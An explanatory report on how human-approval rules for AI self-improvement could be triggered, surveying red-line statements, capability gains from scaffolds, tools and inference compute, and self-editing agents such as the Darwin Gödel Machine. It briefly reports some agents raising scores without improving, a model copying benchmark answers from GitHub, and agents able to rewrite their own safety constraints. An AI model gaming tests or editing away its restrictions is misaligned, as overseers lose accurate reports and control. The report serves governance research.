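# Which changes to an AI system count as improvements that need human approval

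## The approval rule and the parts of an AI system it could reach

An approval rule for artificial intelligence (AI) forbids people and machines from making a certain kind of change to an AI system until a human has agreed. Most proposals aim at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described that prospect in 1966 and called it an intelligence explosion. Working programs that altered themselves came later and were modest. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Its success depended heavily on a user who read the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey, described a "Gödel machine"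 that would not need such a user. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward, whereas an approval rule requires a human's agreement instead of a proof.

Any approval rule needs a trigger, the condition under which a change requires approval. The trigger could be an amount of training computation or a measured gain in ability. The best-known proposal uses the word "improve" as its trigger but does not define it.

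### The Beijing wording and its successors

On 10 and 11 March 2024, computer scientists and governance experts from China and the West met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Participants included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains those conclusions and lists five "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross. The first is that no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement's one-sentence explanation applies this line to exact copies and also to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

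The rule is stricter than it looks. "Be able to" restricts what a system can do, even if it never does it, so a developer who gives an agent write access to its own code may already have broken the rule. "Approval and assistance" requires a person to help make the change as well as agree to it. The rule also covers an AI that builds a successor without changing itself, and because of the word "similar", the successor need not be better than the original.

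The signatories did not say what counts as an improvement. They did call for methods to "operationalize" the red lines before any serious risk of crossing them arose, and they put the burden of proof on developers. They proposed that a country's access to global markets depend on whether its rules met global standards, as judged by an international audit. They wanted immediate national registration of AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. A government would learn from this registration that a company had trained a new model, but it would learn little about what the company, or the model, did to the system afterwards.

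Later calls have mostly loosened the wording. In September 2025 two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call does not mention self-improvement, but in their answers to common questions the organisers give as one example a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". They credit this line to the Chinese and American scientists, but their version adds "significantly", a threshold without a number, and drops both the requirement of human assistance and the clause about new systems. The organisers also note that the campaign does not endorse any specific red line.

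By the autumn of 2026 the demand had become more urgent and no longer included the approval clause. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), made on 24 September by three groups including CeSIA and The Future Society, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The three groups object that companies currently set and judge their own limits, and say governments should use those limits to build a "common, independently verified threshold". They do not define recursive self-improvement or say where the threshold should lie. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reported on 7 September that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted agreed international limits. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, adds that Türk urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until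 research has made it safe.

National leaders have been vaguer still. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), twenty-two leaders and ministers insist that AI stay "under human direction, oversight and control", but do not mention self-improvement. In a more specific statement in July 2026, employees of the AI companies singled out AI systems that begin to design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control (Fortune, 2026). That concern matches the second half of the Beijing line, about new systems, but does not cover an agent that only edits itself.

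A limit that lasts "until it can be done safely" requires governments to decide once what counts as recursive self-improvement, while an approval rule requires somebody to decide at every change whether it is an improvement. The same difficulty arises with American bills on self-improving AI.

The criteria for meaningful human approval also "remain unclear", according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a two-day workshop where 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government policy discussed the Beijing line. The paper widens the line to cover an AI that improves "other AI systems", but it does not supply the missing criteria. It recommends four safeguards for when AI does much of the work of AI development: developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test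 their systems, detect serious misuse of computing power by their own AI agents, tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft. None of the four requires anyone to approve a change, and the paper describes its own thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

The safeguard on understanding comes closest to a criterion. Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep understanding training and testing even as AI takes over the work, and to reject an AI's assessment of safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust that AI. On this view, approval counts only if the approver understands what the change does. That seems right as a test of an approval's quality, but it doesn't help decide which changes should go to the approver.

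### The parts of a working agent

To see which changes are possible, one needs to know what an AI system consists of. Ren and colleagues write a modern agent, at a time t, as a pair:

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t)

Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets and that fix how it responds to an input. Σ stands for everything durable around the model, and it has four parts:

Σ_t = (p_t, m_t, T_t, g_t)

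The prompt p is the written instructions that the model reads. The memory m is what the system saves and reads back in later tasks, together with the policies for storing and finding it. T is the set of outside tools, and g is the control logic that connects the rest. Ren and colleagues call the whole of Σ the scaffold. Engineers often use the word only for the ordinary program that calls the model, splits up tasks, runs tools and checks results. This report uses "scaffold" in that narrower sense, to mean g, because a rule may treat a prompt quite differently from a program.

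In an agent that repairs faults in a company's software, for example, the model takes in text and produces more text, keeping nothing from one call to the next. When a fault report comes in, the scaffold combines the prompt, any relevant memories, a description of the tools and the report into one text and passes it to the model. The model may reply with a request to run a test, in which case the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the agent fixes the fault or stops without fixing it. Plans and partial results accumulate in a working state, which Ren and colleagues write as X and exclude from the definition of the agent because the system normally discards it when the task ends.

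That exclusion matters for their definition of self-improvement, which has two conditions. The change must last beyond the task, though someone may undo it later, and the agent's own activity must bring it about. The agent runs and produces a signal, such as a score, a critique or a proposed edit; an update rule then turns the signal into a durable change. In one family of methods the weights change and everything else stays as it was:

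θ_{t+1} ≠ θ_t, Σ_{t+1} = Σ_t

In the other family the weights stay fixed and something around them changes:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t, Σ_{t+1} ≠ Σ_t

Changes to a model's weights are usually slow and expensive, and they affect its behaviour everywhere. Changes to the system around the model are faster and easier to reverse. Ren and colleagues add that these changes can still substantially alter how an agent behaves and solves problems. The size of the gains possible without retraining has to be measured.

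### Eight test changes

The notation provides test cases for any approval rule. Each row of the table describes one change to the agent that repairs software.

| Test change | Part that changes | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| New pretrained model | θ, replaced whole | The company swaps in a model that it has trained from scratch |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | θ | The model attempts thousands of repairs, and training strengthens whatever led to passing tests |
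| Fine-tuning on self-generated data | θ | The model writes worked repairs and selects the best; a short further round of training uses them |
| Scaffold rewrite | g | The control program now asks for several candidate repairs and tests each one |
| New tool | T | The agent gets a debugger, or an account on a live server |
| Saved memory | m | The agent stores a note on how one module tends to fail and reads it next week |
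| Rewritten prompt | p | The instructions now tell the model to reproduce a fault before repairing it |
| More inference compute | None, or one setting in g | The agent may work on a fault for an hour instead of a minute |

Inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, doesn't fit the notation well. An agent that thinks for longer keeps the same weights, prompt, memory and tools. Only its working state grows, and that is discarded when the task ends. Permanently raising the time limit changes only one number in the scaffold. The rows also overlap in practice. A scaffold that tries several repairs uses more inference compute, and a new tool usually comes with a few new lines of prompt.

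If the agent makes each change itself, with no human involved, a broad reading of the Beijing wording covers the first seven changes, including the new pretrained model, which falls under the clause on new systems. It is unclear whether a longer time limit counts as self-improvement. If we define an AI system as its weights, the same wording covers only three changes. Nothing in the statement shows which reading is correct.

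### Three questions in one verb

The word "improve" combines the questions of which part of the system changed, how much capability rose, and who made the change. The answers can vary independently. An engineer who trains a much stronger model changes the weights and raises capability a great deal, possibly without any AI involvement. An agent that tidies the layout of its own scaffold modifies itself but gains no capability. An agent that rewrites its own prompt and then repairs twice as many faults becomes much more capable without any change to its weights.

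The easiest of these to check is which part changed, because a developer can compare two versions of a file. But the developer can tell little about a change's effect from its location. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with what they call a skill, a reusable update that the agent keeps. An agent that has learned a routine for a certain kind of repair can store it as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, control logic or new weights. The skill is the same in each case, and the part of the system "only names where it is stored".

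Measuring how much capability rose gets closer to what people worry about, but an approval rule requires a human to agree before the change, and the gain shows only in tests afterwards. A developer can make the change in isolation, test the result and then ask for permission to use it. That satisfies a rule about deployment but not the Beijing statement, which requires approval for the improvement itself and for creating the new system. The measured gain also depends on the test, since a change that doubles the number of software bugs an agent fixes may not improve its ability in chemistry. The statement compares abilities only for new systems. It sets no minimum gain for a system that improves itself, so read literally, any gain would need approval.

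The hardest of these questions may be who made the change. Ren and colleagues distinguish an agent that edits its own prompt or tools from one whose behaviour supplies data that a separate procedure uses to train its weights. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the attempts, but engineers may have built the training program, chosen the tasks and started the run. Ren and colleagues still count this as self-improvement because the training signal comes from the agent's own activity. A lawyer looking for the person who acted might well disagree. Clymer and colleagues draw a related line between "recursive software research", in which AI agents improve their own algorithms, and "recursive learning", in which a model writes training data, trains on it and gets better at writing data, all through a fixed mechanism. A reviewer who watched only for new code would miss recursive learning,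 because nobody rewrites any code in that loop.

Ordinary engineering also makes it harder to say who wrote a change. Stuff reports that Anthropic's model Claude generated 80% of the code added to the company's production codebase in May 2026. A rule requiring special approval for every AI-authored change would cover most of the daily work at such a company, but almost none of it if a human became the author by clicking "accept".

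### How an approval rule can fail

An approval rule fails if it misses important changes, which include removing a safeguard as well as raising capability. Ren and colleagues count safety constraints as part of the control logic, so an agent allowed to rewrite its scaffold may be able to rewrite its own restrictions. A rule that covers only weights would miss this change and those in four other rows of the table. Clymer and colleagues want developers to detect unauthorised training runs and excessive inference, both of which use a lot of computing power, but a trigger based on computing power would miss a reworded prompt, which uses almost none. If the trigger is a measured gain, an agent can still make a large gain through small steps that each stay below the threshold, unless the rule adds the steps together.

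A rule can also fail in the opposite way, by covering so many changes that approval becomes a formality. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each save 20 notes to memory a day. At one minute per note, reading them would take about 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people. Few of the notes would matter, and the readers would soon approve whatever came up without the understanding that Clymer and colleagues ask for. Exempting memory would remove this workload, but it would also let an agent store as a note the repair routine that it isn't allowed to train into its weights.

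## How much capability can be added without retraining

The importance of an exemption for changes outside the weights depends on how much those changes can achieve. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure this. It reviewed "post-training enhancements", which are techniques that developers apply to a model after its first, very costly stage of training. The models it surveyed, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, are long obsolete, but researchers still use the unit of measurement it introduced. Its category includes fine-tuning, so it covers small changes to the weights as well as changes outside them.

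### The compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more points on a general knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert every improvement into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. The calculation has four steps:

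1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its score p on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same C that also has the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that an unenhanced model would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the hard one, because hardly anyone trains a whole series of large models just to measure this. Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other people's papers instead of running experiments. Often they could establish only a minimum. If a small model with the enhancement beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the large model's training compute divided by the small model's. Elsewhere they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one mathematics experiment, 200 times more compute had raised the score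 by 20 points, and a better way of training the program that checks answers had raised it by 8 points. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore 200^(8/20), or a factor of about 8.

They sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one of their examples for each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
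| Tool use | Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat the far larger GPT-3 on factual and arithmetic questions | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Examples of step-by-step reasoning took a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM past the largest version on school mathematics | About 9 | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that explores many possible solutions and abandons bad ones, took GPT-3.5 past GPT-4 on short programming exercises | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
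| Solution selection | A small model wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem and a fine-tuned checker picked one, which beat a much larger model without a checker | Over 26 | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data generation | A model wrote programming puzzles, solved them, and trained on the solutions that worked; the smallest model then beat the largest untreated one | Over 22 | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

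Epoch AI, a research group whose staff co-wrote the paper, summarized the result as gains equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. That cost includes only the one-time training. Some of the enhancements also made each use of the model much more expensive, which matters to a company with millions of customers but not to someone who wants one difficult answer.

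The individual numbers are less reliable than the general picture. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well, and a large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps. If ten times more compute adds one point to a score, an enhancement that adds three points is equivalent to 1,000 times more compute. Davidson and colleagues' formula gave one combination of techniques a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, and they noted that some of these estimates seemed implausibly high. They gave no number for many agents, because a bare model can't browse the web or run a program however long it trains, so there is no C′ to estimate. A rule triggered by compute-equivalent gain would have the same problem with a tool that makes a new kind of task possible.

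### Five times better at one thing

Suppose a company has trained a model with 10^26 operations, and a rule requires approval once the training total reaches 4 × 10^26. An engineer fine-tunes the model to use a new debugger, which takes 10^24 operations, or 1% of the original training compute, and brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26. With the debugger, the model repairs software as well as a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would without it, and that larger model would have needed approval. The company could run about 300 such rounds of fine-tuning before the total reached the threshold.

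The rule could instead count equivalent compute, as some companies' safety policies have done under the name "effective compute". The debugger then sets off the trigger if the company tests software repair, where the gain is 5. If the company tests chemistry, the gain may be 1, meaning no improvement. If it tests ten equally weighted kinds of task and only software repair improves, the geometric average is the tenth root of 5, or about 1.17. All three figures are correct for the same agent. A limit on pretraining loss would not register the debugger either, since that loss is measured before any of this work. Toolformer shows that such uneven gains are realistic. Its gain was over 20 on factual questions, but it did not improve on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

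Two enhancements that each give an agent a fivefold gain do not together give it a 25-fold gain. If one helps with software and the other with finding facts, the gain on each task is still fivefold. If both help with software, they may well fix the same failures. Suppose an agent repairs 50 faults out of 100. A debugger alone would let it repair ten more, and so would a second attempt at each fault. If seven of those ten faults are the same in both cases, using both enhancements brings the total to 63, not 70.

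Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns of this kind but found few studies that tested enhancements both separately and together. DeepMind came close in its work on AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. The developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the six account for nearly all of the rise, and the last one lowered the score slightly. Gains also change with the size of the model. Step-by-step prompting usually helped large models more than small ones, so a figure measured on last year's model can be wrong for this year's. An auditor who wants to know what a modified agent can do has to test the finished agent, because its capability can't be worked out from a list of modifications and their separate gains.

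### METR's test of GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an experiment of that kind. Its 195 tasks, drawn from 12 families, included fixing faulty servers, cloning a simple web game and answering hard science questions using a browser. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. Scores had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would hardly have helped.

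METR first kept a very simple scaffold and changed the model inside it, from the raw pretrained GPT-4 to the first public release and then to the June 2023 update. This isolated the effect of OpenAI's own post-training. METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold, adding OpenAI's standard message format, then more tools and better prompts, and finally a step in which the agent drafted eight possible actions and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. METR also ran a shorter series on GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison.

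The raw GPT-4 agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June version on 30%. OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's most elaborate agent. METR's own work raised the score from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. METR also tried two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, and both did worse than its own simplest scaffold.

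The large gain therefore came from changes to the weights after pretraining, so an approval rule covering only newly pretrained models would have missed it. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to improve an agent dramatically once the model's developer has tuned the model well for this kind of work. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates OpenAI's contribution. It could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, so the experiment may understate what an outsider with the weights could do.

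### Scaffolds and tools on newer models

Scaffolds seem to affect programming performance less than they used to. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares published scores on software repair. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of the tasks depending on its scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. Part of the second range may come from the difference between the two Claude models rather than from their scaffolds.

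METR found little effect when it compared its own plain scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the elaborate coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of resampled results, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was significant. The scaffold has a larger effect on cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points but multiplied the tokens used per solved task by up to 40. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, likewise found that for open-weight models, which anyone can download, the scaffold affected cost more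 than accuracy.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with METR's. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR tested the same model and product, so the disagreement must come from the tasks, the budgets or the plain scaffold that Claude Code was compared with. Differences between scaffolds are also harder to detect when scores are already high. The best systems now solve over 99% of the revised benchmark that Dan and colleagues released, so a better scaffold can add almost nothing.

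Tool access can matter more than any of this. While revising the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 were about 16% of the 731 tasks then in the benchmark. Access to GitHub didn't make the model better at programming, but it let the model complete more tasks by looking up the answers, and a trigger based on benchmark scores would register a large gain.

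Outside programming, it is not clear that better models depend less on their scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered the prediction that they do, then tested three scaffolds on five models with questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model, Opus 4.7, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, with a gap of 28 percentage points between its best and worst. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those count as failures. The baseline scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two. The experiment is decent evidence against a general rule that scaffolds matter less as models improve, but it doesn't settle how much they matter.

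*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds, across several benchmarks, that a new scaffold often changes which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. It estimates an 84% probability that these task-by-task differences are larger between scaffolds than between models. A rule that requires approval only when the overall score rises would miss an agent that had lost a few harmless skills and gained a dangerous one.

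### More computing time

Newer models gain more from extra inference compute than older ones, at least where an agent can check its own work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this on hacking exercises in *More compute, more capability*. When the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the best models' time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Because newer models gained more, progress over the past year looks about 60% steeper at the large budget than at the small one.

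In a separate set of simulated attacks on computer networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million gave gains of up to 59%. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that this required no particular technical skill from the operator. The extra tokens do cost money, however, and AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last.

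Results vary widely on other kinds of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, both with the budget that published tests typically allow and with a larger one.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Increase | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
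| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

The gains in the two software tests were small partly because the budget grew so little, but in medical advice even 625 times more tokens produced almost no improvement. The mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any of an agent's successive answers was right. That standard is generous when the user can't tell which answer is right, though a hacker can try each one.

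### Ord's argument about training thresholds

A rule that counts only training compute ignores the extra compute a model can use when answering questions, known as inference compute. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) and developed it in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025). Laws that use training compute to identify the most powerful models assume that capability follows from it, but the estimates Ord relies on suggest that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 operations might therefore match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference compute, yet it would fall below the thresholds of 10^25 in European law and 10^26 in Californian law. Nobody could afford that much inference compute for every customer,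 but someone who wanted help with a chemical weapon would need it for only a handful of questions.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), Fernando Ruiloba Portilla checked the argument against public test results. Ruiloba Portilla did this work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Models trained with about a tenth of the compute of others needed 1.6 million tokens, rather than 111,300, to reach the same score on a set of difficult science questions. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times more, although the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. At those rates, making up for a thousandfold difference in training would take between 3,000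 and 16,000 times more inference, a range that includes Ord's figure of 10,000.

Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about whether using more tokens can keep improving a model. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training do better at any given number. On that evidence, a threshold on training compute still limits how capable a small model can become. However, the data come mainly from tests made up of separate questions, and they leave out sampling many answers and keeping the best. AISI saw no levelling off up to 100 million tokens on its simulated network attacks. The reply to Ord is therefore much stronger for exam questions than for long tasks in which an agent can retry after failing.

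Ord wants to keep the thresholds because models above them also benefit from inference, and the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training. Ord suggests either a lower threshold for models that developers have trained to reason at length, or capability tests that assume a generous inference budget. The lower threshold would cover more models and make the cutoff less clear than it is now. The tests would have to assume a specific budget, which would soon stop being generous.

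Developers can also use extra inference to improve a model's weights. They have a model produce answers using a lot of inference, train a new version to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and its final network played at a professional level even without searching ahead. Ord says this is arguably a form of recursive self-improvement but may not work for language models. A training threshold would at least count the computation. Ruiloba Portilla finds this route harder to dismiss than the other, because the long answers needed as training material are becoming cheap. The cost of reaching a given score on one composite benchmark has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, partly because newer models are smaller and better trained. At that rate, a result that costs 25 times too much today becomes affordable in about nine months.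 The rate is uncertain, and other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000 a year, but even at 27 the wait is only about a year.

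## An agent that rewrites its own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Human engineers wrote the scaffolds in those comparisons. In May 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Japanese company Sakana AI published a system that writes its own scaffold. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a simple coding agent repeatedly edit its own program, keeping the versions that still worked. The model inside the agent (θ in the notation of Ren and colleagues) stayed frozen, while the scaffold (Σ) went through 80 new versions.

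The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite is beneficial before making it. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, because even an obviously useful tool can worsen the performance of a model trained to use a different one. The DGM instead makes the change, then measures its effect.

### One turn of the loop

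The DGM keeps an archive of agents, each of them a complete folder of Python code. At the start the archive holds a single agent with two tools. One runs commands in a terminal, and the other displays files and overwrites them. Each iteration has five steps:

1. **Choice of a parent.** The program picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. **Diagnosis.** A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
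3. **Edit.** The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request on its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects, the strongest children attempt another 140.
5. **Return to the archive.** A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. On SWE-bench about half of the children passed this check.

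The weight of an agent in the first step depends on α, the share of tasks it solves, and n, the number of its working children:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and already has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. A childless agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to become the next parent. The formula keeps weak agents eligible because one of them may contain an idea that proves useful later.

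Nobody approved the individual edits. The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the code changes and kept every version. The agents could not alter the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parent agents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It involved no training, so an approval trigger based on training compute would not have applied.

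### What the edits achieved

The share of SWE-bench tasks the agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better guide because the search used the 50 tasks to select its agents.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

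| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive the agent hardly improved, because one bad edit spoiled everything after it. In the third row, which is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, the original agent did all the editing and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the evolved agents had become better at editing as well as at solving problems. The evidence for this is moderate. The ten-point gap on Polyglot amounts to five tasks, and on SWE-bench the full version cost more than twice as much to run as the one with a fixed editor. But in three repeated runs on Polyglot, the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

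Most of the edits were ordinary engineering. The first agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line of code. One descendant replaced that command with one that swaps a single passage and makes no change if the passage is missing or appears more than once. It also wrote tests for the new command, and many later improvements built on this version. Other edits let the agent view part of a file, make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account and have a model choose the best solution. These edits added tools, rewrote the scaffold and used more inference compute, so a rule about changes to weights would not have covered any of them.

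The best agent's ancestors include two, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A rule requiring approval only for changes that raise the score would have missed both, although the best agent depends on them. In some runs, an agent also raised its score without doing the task better. Such a rule therefore needs tests that the agent cannot influence, and somebody must still check whether a higher score reflects a real improvement.

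Some gains carried over to models the search had not used. With the SWE-bench scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 19.0% to 59.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. The Polyglot scaffold, which the DGM had tested with o3-mini, barely helped stronger models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. An approval based on a scaffold's effect with one model therefore can't automatically extend to another.

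### From better agents to better improvers

A high score doesn't make an agent a good parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia introduced later in 2025, judges an agent by its whole family. As Liu, Liu and colleagues explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the program adds up the successes s and failures f of an agent and all its descendants, then draws a random number from this distribution:

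Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f))

The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent, and κ sets how random the choice is. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks but its descendants solve only 20 of 100, while agent B solves 20 of 60 and its descendants 60 of 100. If both have the same number of children, the DGM is about three times as likely to choose A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose B, whose family has solved 80 of 160 tasks, compared with 50 of 160 for A's. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this family performance would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's original machine, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine has only an estimate from a limited number of tests.

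Liu and colleagues changed the editing step instead. In the two earlier systems, each edit responds to a single failed attempt. Their Mendel Gödel Machine can also show the agent its own attempt at a different task, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the family. A weakness that appears in two failures is more likely to come from the program than from the peculiarities of one task. Evolving only the scaffold raised the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, above the score of OpenAI's far larger GPT-5. With the same scaffold, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9%.

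Later systems also change parts that the DGM kept fixed. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent gives a preliminary judgement before the full test. The reviewer evolves together with the coding agent, so some of the judging is now part of the self-improvement loop.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, also made the improvement procedure itself editable. The DGM's diagnosis step uses fixed instructions that its designers wrote for programming. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs the task and another that edits both parts. On the full Polyglot benchmark, its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's. Hyperagents outperformed the original DGM on tasks other than programming. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, they reached a median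 accuracy of 71% on unseen papers, while the original DGM scored 0. A DGM that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' result.

The most important experiment for an approval rule tested whether skill at making improvements carries over to a new subject. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents scored 0, as the original agent had. The researchers then froze the editing part and let it produce new graders for 50 rounds. The best graders reached a median of 63%, while those that the original editing part produced stayed at 0. Transferring only the evolved editing part gave 62%, and transferring only the task part gave 10%. Testing the evolved hyperagents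 on mathematics grading before those 50 rounds would have shown no gain, although the hyperagents had become much better at building graders.

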